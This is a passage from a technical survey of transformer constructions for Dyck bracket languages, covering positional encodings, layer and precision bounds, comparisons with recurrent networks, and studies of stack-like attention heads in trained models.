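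With j/n², the right answer depends on the rival being close. The wrong depth costs the rival 0.00106 and each later position gains it 0.0001, so an open bracket of depth 3 that came 11 positions after the `{` would win. (The printed score omits the factor of 20, but the totals next to it include it.)

The same crowding affects the feed-forward network, which has to test whether two numbers a and b are equal even though unequal numbers may differ by only about 1/n². Yao and colleagues use layer normalisation to magnify the difference. They compute x = ReLU(a − b) and y = ReLU(1/n² − x), then normalise the pair (x, y). If a equals b, the pair is (0, 1/n²), which becomes (0, 1). If a is larger by at least 1/n², the pair is (x, 0), which becomes (1, 0). A second pair covers the case where b is larger. The threshold 1/n² is not one of the three positional values, so the simplest option is to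 add it as a fourth.

Yao and colleagues doubt that networks would learn this version in practice, since it depends on extra conditions such as having n in the input.

### Position from the start token

Hayakawa and Sato use no positional encoding. Their networks compute positions from the start token and the future mask, and handle Dyck-k without an explicit limit on depth or length.

In the first layer, a head gives the start token a score of a, which is a constant, and every bracket a score of 0. At position i, softmax then gives the start token a weight of e^a/(e^a + i), and the i brackets together get i/(e^a + i). The start token's share shrinks as more brackets become visible. The head returns both shares, and normalisation turns them into the cosine and sine of the angle

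φ(i) = arctan(i/e^a).

The normalisation here is the RMS version, which divides by the root mean square of the entries and does not subtract their mean.

| Position i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token's share, e^a = 8 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Brackets' share, e^a = 8 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Angle, e^a = 8 | 0° | 7.1° | 14.0° | 26.6° | 36.9° | 45.0° |
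| Angle, e^a = 1 | 0° | 45.0° | 63.4° | 76.0° | 80.5° | 82.9° |

The angle grows with every position but never reaches 90°. Like i/n, it preserves the order of the positions and stays within a fixed range, but it doesn't require dividing by n.

The second layer computes the depth with the same attention weights, but now gives each open bracket the value 1 and each close bracket −1. The head therefore returns d_i/(e^a + i) along with the start token's share. Normalising these two values gives a direction with angle θ(d) = arctan(d/e^a). The start token provides both the positions and the divisor for the counts.

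Each of these directions needs its own layer, because a feed-forward step has only one normalisation, which divides all its entries by the same number. Generation needs three layers: one for positions, one for depths and one to look up the stack top. Recognition needs five because it adds a layer to compute d_i + 1, the depth at which it looks up a close bracket's partner, and a last layer to collect the errors. The third layer computes d_i + 1 by giving the start token an additional value of e^(−a). Softmax weights the start token e^a times as heavily as a bracket, so this adds exactly 1 to the count.

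The constructions of Yao and colleagues need only two and three layers because they take the position as an input and allow several normalisations in one feed-forward step. Hayakawa and Sato cite an earlier two-layer network without positional encodings, but it needs a width on the order of k²D², compared with log k for their own.

### The depth and position terms

In the lookup layer for generation, position i gives position j the score

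C₁ × (depth term) + (position term),

and a second constant, C₂, multiplies the whole and acts as the attention scale. For an open bracket, the depth term is cos(θ(d_i) − θ(d_j)), which is 1 if the depths are equal and less otherwise. A close bracket gets 2 less. The start token always gets exactly 1, whatever the depth at position i. The position term is −sin(φ(i) − φ(j)), which rises from −sin φ(i) at the start token to 0 at position i itself.

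With e^a = 8 and C₁ = 200, the scores at position 6 of the running example are as follows.

| Position j | Symbol | Depth | Depth term | Position term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 | 1 | −0.600 | 199.40 |
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 0.9927 | −0.496 | 198.05 |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | 1 | −0.388 | 199.61 |
| 3 | `]` | 1 | −1.0073 | −0.281 | −201.73 |
| 4 | `{` | 2 | 1 | −0.179 | 199.82 |
| 5 | `(` | 3 | 0.9935 | −0.085 | 198.62 |
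| 6 | `)` | 2 | −1 | 0 | −200.00 |

The `{` at position 4 gets the highest attention score. The start token matches every depth but has the lowest position term, so it scores highest only if no open bracket matches.

The recogniser adds a third term that directs open brackets to the start token, since they have no partner to check yet. The generator has to drop this term, although Hayakawa and Sato say that it differs from the recogniser only in the depth it looks up. A bracket that has just been opened is at the top of the stack, but with the term in place the generator would treat the stack as empty.

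### Why a maximum length remains

C₁ must be large enough that a wrong depth always lowers the attention score by more than a later position can raise it. The position term varies by less than 1, so it is enough for C₁ × (1 − cos(θ(d_i) − θ(d_j))) to exceed 1 for all unequal depths. (The printed condition omits the "1 −".) The proof requires only a sufficiently large constant, but the angles for large depths crowd together near 90°, so the required C₁ grows without limit as depth increases.

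With the constants from the example, the head fails at depth 27. After 28 open brackets and one close bracket, the stack top is the open bracket at position 27. The bracket at position 28 is already closed, but its wrong depth lowers its score by only 0.0095 while its later position raises it by 0.0098, so it scores higher than the stack top. Any fixed C₁ fails in this way at some depth, even with exact arithmetic. The network therefore still has a maximum depth, now set by its weights instead of its input.

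The constant a involves a similar choice. The next table assumes depths of up to 10 and strings of up to 700 symbols. The last column gives the scale at which a bracket at position 700 gets 100 times the weight of a bracket of the same depth at position 698.

| e^a | C₁ required | C₂ required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 10 | 720 | 110,000 |
| 700 | 980,000 | 3,200 |

Depths are easiest to separate if e^a is close to the maximum depth, and positions if it is close to the maximum length. Hayakawa and Sato use the same a for both, but the construction doesn't require it. With e^a = 700 in the first layer and 10 in the second, a C₁ of 720 and a C₂ of 3,200 would be enough. The angle for position i would then be arctan(i/700), a slightly nonlinear version of i/n.

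Hayakawa and Sato assume real numbers of infinite precision and acknowledge that their network may not work with the 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit numbers used today. 16-bit floating-point numbers are too coarse even for the best combination above. Near 720, they are 0.5 apart, while the scores of two candidates two positions apart can differ by as little as 0.0014, so rounding would make the scores equal.

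### Without a start token

A network with no positional encoding and no start token can't always distinguish the first position from later ones. In `((`, the first position attends only to itself and the second attends to two copies of the same vector. Any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so every layer computes the same result at both positions.

The problem disappears if the first two symbols differ. Hayakawa and Sato assume that the symbols' vectors are distinct and of equal length, and prove that one block can then mark the first position with a 1 and all others with a 0. Averaging vectors of equal length gives a shorter vector unless they are all identical, and this difference in length distinguishes the first position from later ones.

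They use this to derive a seven-layer network that generates the strings of Dyck-k whose first two symbols differ, and a nine-layer network that recognises Dyck-k with probability at least 1 − 1/k. If all types are equally likely, the second symbol repeats the first with probability at most 1/k, so the lower bound for eight types is 87.5%.

All these networks apply normalisation inside the feed-forward step, after its first linear map, which is not where language models usually apply it. To test whether this does any harm, Hayakawa and Sato trained four language models of 124 million parameters: one with this placement, one with each of the two common placements, and one with no normalisation. On the WikiText-103 dataset, their placement reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 19.17, compared with 19.11 and 19.44 for the common placements and 21.25 without normalisation. On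 OpenWebText, it did slightly worse than both common placements, with 21.32 against 20.82 and 20.83. The unusual placement thus seems workable at this size, though one run per model is weak evidence.

### Ties settled by rule

The masked hard-attention networks of Yang, Chiang and Angluin don't need a position encoding or a start token to break ties, because each head always picks either the leftmost or the rightmost of the tied positions, according to a fixed rule.

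Whether a head should choose the leftmost or rightmost candidate depends on the direction its mask lets it search. In the second layer of the layer-per-level construction, the unmatched brackets to the left of the `}` at position 7 are the `(` at position 1 and the `{` at position 4. A head searching left from the `}` must choose the rightmost candidate, `{`, because that is its partner, while the `(` is the bottom of the stack. A head that searches to the right needs the leftmost candidate.

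Such a tie-breaking rule is still an assumption about position. It acts like a tie-break term too small to outweigh any other difference in score. Softmax gives equal scores equal weights, so at position 6 a depth-matching head without a tie-break term would return an equal mix of `[` and `{`.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* states that hard-attention transformers with strict future masks and no position encodings recognise every star-free language if they break ties by choosing the rightmost position. The star-free languages, which the next section explains, include Dyck-(k,D). Without past masks, the equivalent formula can refer only to earlier positions, and it may be exponentially longer than one that can also refer to later positions.

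The rule could also replace i/n in the depth-matching head of the two-layer construction. The start token already provides 1/i, so, apart from the length limit, that network would need no positional encoding. But its first layer could not use hard attention, because it has to average over many positions.

### Early tests of encodings

In 2021, Yao and colleagues tested whether trained networks benefit from a scalar encoding. They trained transformers to predict the next symbol in Dyck-(8,10) strings, using 2 million symbols in strings up to 700 symbols long, and tested them on strings of 701 to 1,400 symbols. The networks had 1 to 10 layers, one head per layer and vectors of 30 numbers. Each network encoded positions with the sine and cosine waves of Vaswani and colleagues, a learned vector for each position, or the scalar i/6000 for position i. Yao and colleagues measured how often a network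 gave the correct close bracket more than 80% of the total probability it gave to close brackets.

On new strings of up to 700 symbols, all three encodings gave near-perfect accuracy with two or more layers. On the longer strings, only the scalar encoding did, and the other two fell short even with 10 layers. The learned vectors for positions beyond 700 had received no training, and the networks had not been trained on the sine and cosine values for those positions. The scalar also took new values, up to 0.23 compared with 0.12 in training, but they kept increasing linearly with position.

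The scalar also worked well in other languages. Across 16 combinations of 2 to 128 bracket types and depths of 3 to 15, two-layer networks scored above 99.9% at the training lengths and above 94% at up to twice those lengths.

This is good evidence that a network can learn to use such a scalar. It is weaker evidence about why the other encodings failed, because the scalar differed from them in two ways. It was a single number, and it had its own entry, whereas the networks added the other encodings to the symbols' vectors.

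The scalar's advantage didn't carry over to ordinary text. Yao and colleagues also trained two language models to fill in missing words in WikiText-103. After 150 passes through the data, the model with the scalar had a validation loss of 1.55, compared with 1.31 for the model with learned vectors. In models that predict the next word, using no position encoding gave the same loss curves as learned vectors. Yao and colleagues attributed this to the mask, which itself provides some information about position.

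Hayakawa and Sato pursued that observation in 2024. They trained transformers on Dyck-8, again on strings of up to 700 symbols. They compared four versions, with and without a positional encoding and with and without a start token, and averaged each result over five runs. At the training lengths, the networks with an encoding were more accurate. On strings of 701 to 840 symbols, their accuracy fell sharply, while the networks without an encoding lost only a little. The start token made no noticeable difference.

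Hayakawa and Sato suggest that explicit position encodings may harm generalisation to longer strings, but their test was mild, with strings at most 20% longer than those in training. The scalar position encoding of Yao and colleagues worked at twice the training length, so the harm probably depends on the encoding.

### Nine encodings on longer strings

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, from October 2026, sets a much harder test. It trains networks on strings of 8 to 32 bracket pairs and tests them on up to 256. The networks come in three sizes, with two, four or eight layers, and use nine ways of handling position:

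- no encoding, with or without an extra start token;
- sine and cosine waves;
- rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and a rescaled variant called YaRN;
- four relative encodings (T5, Shaw, DeBERTa and ALiBi), which adjust attention according to the distance between two positions.

This makes 27 configurations, each with five training runs, or 135 networks per language. A string counts as correct only if the network predicts the exact set of legal next symbols at every position. To solve a language, a single network has to get at least 90% of strings right at every length. A separate experiment trains and tests four-layer networks with RoPE on strings of the same length.

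| Language | Same length in training and testing | Training on up to 32 pairs, testing on up to 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(1,4) | solved up to 256 pairs | not solved |
| Dyck-(2,4) | solved up to 256 pairs | not solved |
| Dyck-1 | solved up to 64 pairs | solved by 1 of 135 networks |
| Dyck-2 | solved up to 64 pairs | not solved |

The only network that succeeded had four layers, no positional encoding and the extra start token. The extra token may not have been necessary, because every string in the experiment already begins with a start symbol, and a single success could be luck.

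That success doesn't show that the network can find the stack top, because with one bracket type it has no type to look up. It only has to determine whether the depth is zero, which it can do from the sign of d_i/i. The bounded version also requires it to detect when the depth reaches 4 by comparing d_i/i with 4/i, which may be why no network solved Dyck-(1,4) at the longer lengths.

These failures don't contradict the near-perfect results from 2021. Yao and colleagues trained on much longer strings, tested on strings only twice as long as those, and scored each close bracket separately. A string of 256 pairs requires 513 correct predictions. If errors were independent, a network would need 99.98% accuracy per prediction to complete 90% of such strings without a mistake.

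The nine encodings also don't include a scalar such as i/6000. ALiBi comes closest, because it lowers every score in proportion to the distance i − j. For a given position i, this is equivalent to adding a term proportional to j, so it acts as a tie-break term with a fixed divisor. But ALiBi applies the penalty in every head, including one that should count with uniform attention, whereas a head can ignore a scalar that has its own entry.

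Another task in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, 1-hop induction, tests only the search for the latest match. The network finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and returns the symbol after it. This resembles the depth-matching head, but it matches symbols instead of depths. Five of the 27 configurations solved the task at up to eight times the training length, which the paper attributes to relative encodings. The only configuration that succeeded on Dyck-1, which requires just counting, had no positional encoding. Dyck-2 requires both counting and finding the latest match, and no configuration solved it at the longer lengths.

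## How many layers and how much precision are needed

The table compares the networks described so far with a counting network that this section explains. Width is the number of values that each position stores per layer, up to a constant factor.

| Network | Layers | Width | Attention | Masks | Bits per number | Native task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-per-level | D + 1 | log k | hard | future and past | order log n | recognition |
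| Two-layer, depth up to D | 2 (3 for recognition) | log k | uniform, then hard | future | order log n | generation |
| Two-layer, any depth | 2 | log k | uniform, then hard | future | order log n | generation |
| No positional encoding | 3 (5 for recognition) | log k | softmax | future | unlimited | both |
| Hard attention with a tie rule | D + 1 | fixed for given k and D | hard | future and past | fixed | recognition |
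| Counting | 3 | kD | uniform | future | fixed, except inside attention | recognition |

Some of these costs come from a particular design, while others apply to every network of the same kind.

### One layer is too few

A hard-attention head copies the vector of a single position. If 50 different vectors are possible before a layer with one such head, then only about 50 × 50 are possible after it, however long the string is. Without a positional encoding, a fixed number of layers can therefore produce only a fixed number of different vectors, too few to give every depth its own. Uniform attention averages over all visible positions, so its output can take more values as the string grows. This is why the two-layer construction can count brackets in one step and the layer-per-level construction can't. Yang and colleagues' *Cookbook* lists uniform averaging as possible with softmax, but not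 with attention that always picks a single position.

Even with softmax, one layer is not enough at any practical width. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer that recognises Dyck-(2,2) needs a width proportional to the length of the string. The proof is based on how many bits two people must exchange to check the string when one has the symbols at the odd positions and the other has those at the even positions.

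In `([][])`, the odd positions hold `(`, `]` and `]`. The only even symbols that complete them are a `[` before each `]` and a `)` at the end. In every string in Dyck-(2,2), the odd symbols determine the even ones in this way. The first odd symbol can be either open bracket, and each later one can be any of the four brackets, so a string of length n has 2^(n−1) possible odd halves. Each odd half needs a different even half, so the first person must be able to send 2^(n−1) different messages, which takes n − 1 bits.

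A single attention layer has to pass the same information through a weighted sum. The first person could compute the part of the sum that comes from the odd positions and send it to the second. That part contains only as many numbers as the head is wide, so the width has to grow with n unless the numbers themselves get longer. A second layer avoids the problem because it can work with vectors that already combine several positions. (The bound does not settle whether a narrow two-layer network can recognise the language. The known construction uses three layers.)

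### Hard attention and the star-free languages

Yang and colleagues show that networks using hard attention with strict masks and no positional encoding recognise exactly the star-free languages.

A star-free language can be built from single symbols, the empty string and the empty set by union, concatenation and complement (taking all strings that are not in a language). The definition leaves out the star operation, which repeats a pattern any number of times. Dyck-(1,1), the language of `()()()` and similar strings, is star-free because it consists of all strings that do not start with `)`, do not end with `(`, and do not contain `((` or `))`. The language of strings made of an even number of a's is not star-free.

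Dyck-(k,D) is star-free for every fixed D. By a classical theorem, a language is star-free if its finite-state machine never cycles through two or more states when it reads the same string repeatedly. For brackets, the states are the possible stacks, plus one for rejection. If the repeated string has unequal numbers of open and close brackets, the depth eventually leaves the permitted range and the machine rejects. If the numbers are equal, the string replaces some brackets at the top of the stack with the same number of its own. Reading the string again either replaces those with identical brackets or causes a rejection, so the machine settles in one state.

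The masks must be strict. If positions can attend to themselves, these networks recognise only languages in which doubling a symbol makes no difference. Doubling the first symbol of `()` gives `(()`, which is unbalanced, so they can't recognise any of the bracket languages.

### Whether the number of layers must grow with depth

The star-free theorem guarantees a network for each D but does not determine how many layers it needs. Yang and colleagues prove that each additional layer makes some new language recognisable, but their examples are not bracket languages. Each example consists of the strings of a's, b's and c's that contain a long enough run of a's once the c's are deleted.

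For brackets, a lower bound follows from older work on the dot-depth hierarchy. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) explains that this hierarchy sorts the star-free languages by how many nested concatenations they need. According to *Dot-depth three, return of the J-class* (2024), Brzozowski and Knast proved that the hierarchy has infinitely many levels, and Thomas showed that a language is at level n or below if logical formulas with at most n alternating blocks of "there is" and "for all" can define it. The bracket languages are a standard example of a family whose level keeps rising, since Dyck-(1,D) is at level D and no lower.

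In the logic that Yang and colleagues use, one attention layer corresponds to conditions of the form "there is an earlier position with property B, and every position since then has property A". Each such condition adds one "there is" and one "for all", so a network with L layers corresponds to formulas with at most 2L blocks. A network therefore needs at least D/2 layers to recognise Dyck-(1,D), whatever its width. The same bound holds for Dyck-(k,D), since a network for k bracket types must also handle strings that use only one type.

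For D = 10, this gives a minimum of 5 layers, and the known construction has 11. Hard attention without positional encodings therefore needs more layers as D grows, though the exact number is uncertain by a factor of about two. The argument does not strictly cover the original layer-per-level construction, which uses the positional encoding i/n, but needs it only to break ties.

### Counting needs more width instead of more layers

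Softmax transformers do not necessarily need more layers to handle more deeply nested brackets. C-RASP is a version of RASP in which the only way to move information between positions is to count how many positions so far satisfy a condition. The depth of a program is the number of counts nested inside one another. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, prove that programs of depth L recognise the same languages as L-layer softmax transformers with a future mask, a start token and no positional encoding. The transformers in this result round every number to a fixed precision except the sums inside attention.

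The same paper proves a depth hierarchy for these networks. Its test languages consist of strings with a given number of alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as `aabbba`, which has three. Recognising m blocks takes m layers. Predicting the next symbol is slightly easier, and in theory L layers can handle L + 2 blocks but not L + 3. Trained networks came close to this. With one layer, they scored 100% on three blocks and 22% on four. With two layers, they scored 100% on four blocks and 51% on five. With ten layers, they scored only 62% on twelve blocks, which ten layers should have been able to handle.

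This hierarchy concerns the order of blocks, not how deeply brackets nest. Yang and colleagues give a depth-2 program for Dyck-1 that works for any amount of nesting. The first layer of counting gives the nesting depth, and the second counts the prefixes where that depth is negative.

With several types and a depth limit, one more layer is enough. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* states that Dyck-(k,D) has a counting program of depth at most three, with a number of variables proportional to kD. One such program works as follows:

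- the first layer counts open and close brackets to find the depth at every position;
- the second layer counts, for each type and each level from 1 to D, how many brackets have opened and closed there;
- the third layer counts the positions at which a type has closed more often than it has opened at some level, or at which the depth is out of range.

The program accepts if the last count is zero and the final depth is zero. A bracket's level is its adjusted depth, as in the RASP program, so partners always share a level. In the running example `([]{()})`, the brackets still open after each position are:

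| After position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | `(` | `(` | `(` | `(` | `(` | `(` | `(` | |
| Level 2 | | `[` | | `{` | `{` | `{` | | |
| Level 3 | | | | | `(` | | | |

If the `}` at position 7 were a `]`, level 2 would have one opening square bracket and two closing ones, so the program would reject the string.

Every position has its own copy of the entire stack in its counts, so this network never looks up the stack top, but it needs more width. According to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), a transformer can implement a counting program with a width of about twice the number of program variables. For 100 bracket types and a depth limit of 10, this program needs about 1,000 differences between counts, whereas the depth-matching head needs only a seven-bit type code and a few other numbers.

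The number of layers also grows with the depth of the structure in a recent construction for a different class of languages. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) build transformers for grammars without recursion, in which every derivation tree has the same height d. These transformers have d transformer blocks followed by 5d + 7 feed-forward layers. Each block combines the symbols of one level into the phrases of the next, from the bottom of the tree upwards.

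Attention in this construction depends only on position, so a head cannot find a bracket's partner by depth. Instead, each block has a separate head for every possible tree shape. Brackets would need a very large number of heads, because 40 brackets nested at most three deep can already form 63,245,986 patterns. The grammars also generate only finite languages, whereas Dyck-(k,D) is infinite. Nandakumar and colleagues show that d blocks are enough, but they do not prove that fewer would fail.

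### A precision bound that does not hold

All three of Yao and colleagues' constructions use numbers with on the order of log n bits. Fixed precision is enough for hard attention to recognise Dyck-(1,2), because Yang and colleagues' program for that language compiles into a fixed-precision hard-attention network. This contradicts Yao and colleagues' Theorem 4.3, which states that no hard-attention network can recognise even Dyck-(k,2) if its precision grows more slowly than log n. Yang and colleagues point out the contradiction in a footnote and report that Binghui Peng, one of Yao's co-authors, told them that the key lemma is false.

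The proof's strategy is to make the network ignore most of its input. With p bits of position information, each position starts with one of at most (2k + 2)2^p vectors, and the number of possible vectors stays limited through a fixed number of layers. For each head, the proof ranks the possible vectors by score and places a few matched pairs of brackets so that the head attends to their vectors. According to the lemma, each position's vector then depends only on its own symbol. If p is small compared with log n, this fixes only about 1% of the string, and the network misses errors in the rest.

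A head that reads the previous symbol is a counterexample to the lemma. It gives every earlier position the same score and breaks ties in favour of the latest. Fixing 1% of the string can't force the head to attend to fixed symbols, because almost every position still attends to an unfixed neighbour. The proof's ranking assumes that a tie between two different vectors always goes to the same vector, but here it goes to whichever comes last.

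A network with fewer than log n bits can't give all n positions different codes, which was the intuition behind the theorem. For example, a network that stores i/n needs about 10 bits to distinguish 700 positions. But a network can use a mask and a tie rule to determine which of two brackets came later, without a code for either position.

### Fixed precision with softmax

Softmax attention has no tie rule, and rounding affects it more than it affects hard attention. When a head spreads its attention evenly over n positions, each gets a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero once n is large enough. This happens at about 33 million positions in standard 16-bit floating point and at about 1,000 in a common 8-bit format.

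Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, show that softmax transformers that round every number, with a strict future mask and no positional encoding, can determine whether something has occurred earlier in the string, but not what occurred most recently. They recognise exactly the languages of finite-state machines that never return to a state they have left. A bracket checker returns to the empty stack after every `()`, so these transformers cannot recognise even Dyck-(1,1).

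*Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) shows that adding heads that attend only to nearby positions makes Dyck-(1,1) recognisable, since a network can check it by comparing neighbours. Dyck-(1,2) is still not recognisable, because a long run of `()()()` looks the same locally whether it stands alone or inside an outer pair, and the network can't distinguish the two cases.

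| Network, without positional encoding | Dyck-(1,1) | Dyck-(1,2) | Dyck-(k,D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention with a tie rule, fixed precision | yes | yes | yes, with layers growing with D |
| Softmax, every number rounded | no | no | no |
| The same, with local heads added | yes | no | not for D of 2 or more |
| Softmax, sums inside attention not rounded | yes | yes | yes, with three layers |

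The second and fourth rows describe nearly the same network. Keeping the sums inside attention exact lets it count at any length, and counting is enough for every bounded bracket language. Neither row is quite realistic. Real hardware rounds these sums, but researchers train and test bracket networks on strings far too short for 16-bit weights to round to zero.

### Hahn's two limits on unbounded depth

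Hahn proved two limits for Dyck-2, one for hard attention and one for soft attention, and they rest on different assumptions.

The first applies to networks with a fixed number of layers and heads in which every head uses hard attention. For any such network, one can fix 10% of the symbols so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the others, however long the string is. The fixed symbols are chosen to attract the heads' attention, as in Yao and colleagues' attempted proof. Hahn's version allows any positional encoding, any feed-forward function and unlimited precision, but no masks.

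To apply this to brackets, Hahn first makes the opening fifth of the string all open brackets and the last fifth all close brackets. The middle can still be correct or incorrect, but the network's output depends on almost none of it. This argument needs nesting that grows with the string, since a string of 700 symbols begins with 140 open brackets. The result is therefore compatible with a network for Dyck-(k,D), where nesting depth is at most D. The limit also does not apply to the two-layer construction for unbounded depth, because its first layer averages, so it is not hard attention.

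The second limit applies to softmax networks whose components are all smooth, meaning that none can magnify a small difference by more than a fixed factor. In a string of n symbols, each symbol contributes only about 1/n to an average, so changing one symbol changes the output by about 1/n. A recogniser can still answer correctly on long strings, because a tiny difference can be on the right side of a threshold, but it cannot do so with confidence.

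Bounding the depth does not help with this second limit. In the earlier depth-2 example of a `(` followed by a thousand copies of `[]`, the type of the final close bracket depends on only one of the 2,001 symbols before it.

Layer normalisation breaks the smoothness assumption. Suppose that D = 3 and the depth at position 700 is 1. Changing one earlier close bracket to an open one raises this depth to 3. The averages that encode the depth change by 2/700, or about 0.003. After normalisation, the depth vector changes from (0.970, 0.243) to (0.555, 0.832), a difference more than a hundred times as large. The magnification grows in proportion to the position, so no fixed factor bounds it. Yao and colleagues say this is why their version for unlimited depth does not contradict Hahn. The second layer of that version also breaks the assumption, because it uses hard attention, or a softmax whose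 scale grows with n.

In practice, layer normalisation can magnify a small difference by a factor of at most about 316, assuming the common constant of 0.00001 is added to the variance. Hahn's argument then applies again, but it only becomes restrictive at greater input lengths.

### Memory compared with a recurrent network

Hewitt and colleagues proved that memory of order D log k is necessary and sufficient for a recurrent network to generate Dyck-(k,D). It is necessary because D open brackets can produce k^D different stacks, each requiring a different sequence of close brackets. The network's state must distinguish all of these stacks, which takes D log₂ k bits. For 8 types and a maximum depth of 10, that is 30 bits.

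The two-layer transformer stores order log k numbers at each position, regardless of D, because it can look up earlier open brackets when it needs them. A recurrent network has to carry the whole stack forward. Yao and colleagues describe this as a memory advantage, but note that each number needs order log n bits instead of a fixed number of bits, and that the running time grows with n² instead of n.

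The measure also counts only the memory of a single position. To generate the next symbol, the transformer has to keep the vectors of all earlier positions. With 8 numbers of 10 bits each, a string of 700 symbols takes 56,000 bits. Each vector is smaller than the recurrent network's state, but the transformer's total memory is much larger.

Yao and colleagues also compared a trained two-layer transformer, which used the scalar position encoding, with a trained one-layer LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. On Dyck-(8,10) strings longer than those in training, the transformer first exceeded 90% accuracy with vectors of 20 numbers per layer, and the LSTM with 40. To exceed 95%, the transformer needed 30 and the LSTM needed 50. Part of this gap depends on what one counts, because the transformer has two layers, while an LSTM keeps two vectors at each step.

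In tests on 16 bracket languages, with vectors of at most 50 numbers, the LSTM fell below 80% in three languages where the transformer stayed above 94%: Dyck-(32,15), Dyck-(128,10) and Dyck-(128,15). These are the only three of the 16 for which D log₂ k is greater than 50, as expected if the LSTM used about one number for each bit of the stack. The match may be partly a coincidence, since each number could in principle store more than one bit.

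## Whether trained networks contain such a head

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may find different ones. Researchers have trained small transformers on bracket strings and examined the second layer, where the two-layer construction has its depth-matching head. In several of these networks, a second-layer head attends to the nearest unmatched open bracket. That alone does not show that the head finds the bracket by comparing depths, or that the network relies on the head.

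### The first stack-like head

In 2020, before Yao and colleagues published their constructions, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with four heads per layer and 256 numbers per position. For each language from Dyck-1 to Dyck-4, they used 32,000 training strings of 2 to 50 symbols. They trained one version of each network with a start token and one without. They counted a string as correct only if the network predicted the exact set of possible next brackets at every position.

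With the start token, each symbol in the second layer gave nearly all its attention to one position, either the last unmatched open bracket or the start token. In the string `([([])])`, the third of the four heads shows this pattern. As the four brackets close, it attends to the `(` at position 3, the `[` at position 2, the `(` at position 1 and finally the start token. If it simply attended to the most recent open bracket, it would stay on the `[` at position 4 throughout.

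Ebrahimi and colleagues counted a network's attention as stack-compatible on a string if, at every close bracket that left another bracket open, at least one head gave its highest score to the stack top. With the start token, compatibility was perfect at the training lengths and declined on longer strings. Accuracy also declined, and its correlation with compatibility across lengths of 50 to 100 was at least about 0.9.

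| Network trained on Dyck-2 | Accuracy, 76–100 symbols | Accuracy, 102–126 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with start token | 93% | 59% |
| Transformer without | 15% | about 0% |
| LSTM with start token | 87% | 71% |
| LSTM without | 88% | 73% |

Accuracy fell with depth as well as length. For the transformer with the start token, it dropped from about 94% at depth 10 to about 72% at depth 20.

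The start token helped the transformer but not the LSTM, which suggests that it matters for attention in particular. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the benefit to the token's role as an empty stack. The token may also have helped the network compute depth, since it supplies the divisor for the counts in the hand-built networks. On Dyck-1, where a network only needs to know whether the depth is zero, the transformer scored at least 98.9% even without the token.

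On Dyck-2 strings of 40 to 50 symbols, the version without the start token had near-perfect accuracy but almost zero compatibility. It had evidently learned to solve the task, at least at those lengths, without a head that points to the stack top.

### A rule that makes matched pairs cancel

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) formalized and proved this warning in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. They call a method "myopic" if it examines one part of a network, such as an attention map or a weight matrix, in isolation.

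The analysis covers two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type, its depth, and whether it is open or closed. In the second layer, the value vector of each visible bracket is multiplied by e to the power of its attention score, and the results are added together. Layer normalisation follows immediately and removes softmax's common divisor, so only the direction of the sum matters.

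A matched pair has no effect on which brackets may come next. Wen and colleagues prove that the two vectors from such a pair must therefore add up to zero. Write x for an open bracket, x̄ for its partner, q for the close bracket that is attending, a(x, q) for the attention score and v(x) for the value with its mean subtracted. The requirement is

e^a(x, q) v(x) + e^a(x̄, q) v(x̄) = 0.

The two values must point in opposite directions, and the scores must make up for any difference in their lengths. Taking logarithms gives

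a(x, q) − a(x̄, q) = ln(|v(x̄)| / |v(x)|).

The right-hand side does not contain q. The difference between the scores of an open bracket and its partner must therefore be the same for every close bracket that attends to them. This is the balance condition. In terms of the vectors e(·) from the first layer and the second layer's key and query matrices, it is

(e(x) − e(x̄))ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (e(q) − e(q′)) = 0

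for every matched pair x, x̄ and any two close brackets q and q′ that leave something open.

The condition restricts the difference within each pair but otherwise barely constrains the scores. A head could give one pair ten times as much weight as another, or give all positions the same weight, and still satisfy it.

### Why unbalanced pairs cause errors

The proof resembles the pumping lemma from formal language theory, which repeats part of a string until a machine with limited memory gives a wrong answer. The proof starts with a prefix that ends in a close bracket and still has at least one bracket open. Inserting β copies of a matched pair does not change the stack. If each copy adds a non-zero vector s, the sum changes from w to w + βs, and its direction approaches that of s as β grows.

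Suppose that an unmatched `(` contributes (1, 0), an unmatched `[` contributes (−1, 0), and every matched pair leaves (0, 0.1).

| Matched pairs inserted | Sum if `(` is open | Sum if `[` is open | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 180° |
| 10 | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 90° |
| 100 | (1, 10) | (−1, 10) | 11° |
| 1,000 | (1, 100) | (−1, 100) | 1° |

One prefix needs a `)` and the other a `]`, but their sums become almost indistinguishable after normalisation. Since the feed-forward network is continuous, its predictions for the two prefixes converge as well, and at least one of them must be wrong. Only s = 0 avoids this at every length. (The proof also assumes that every value is non-zero once its mean is subtracted.)

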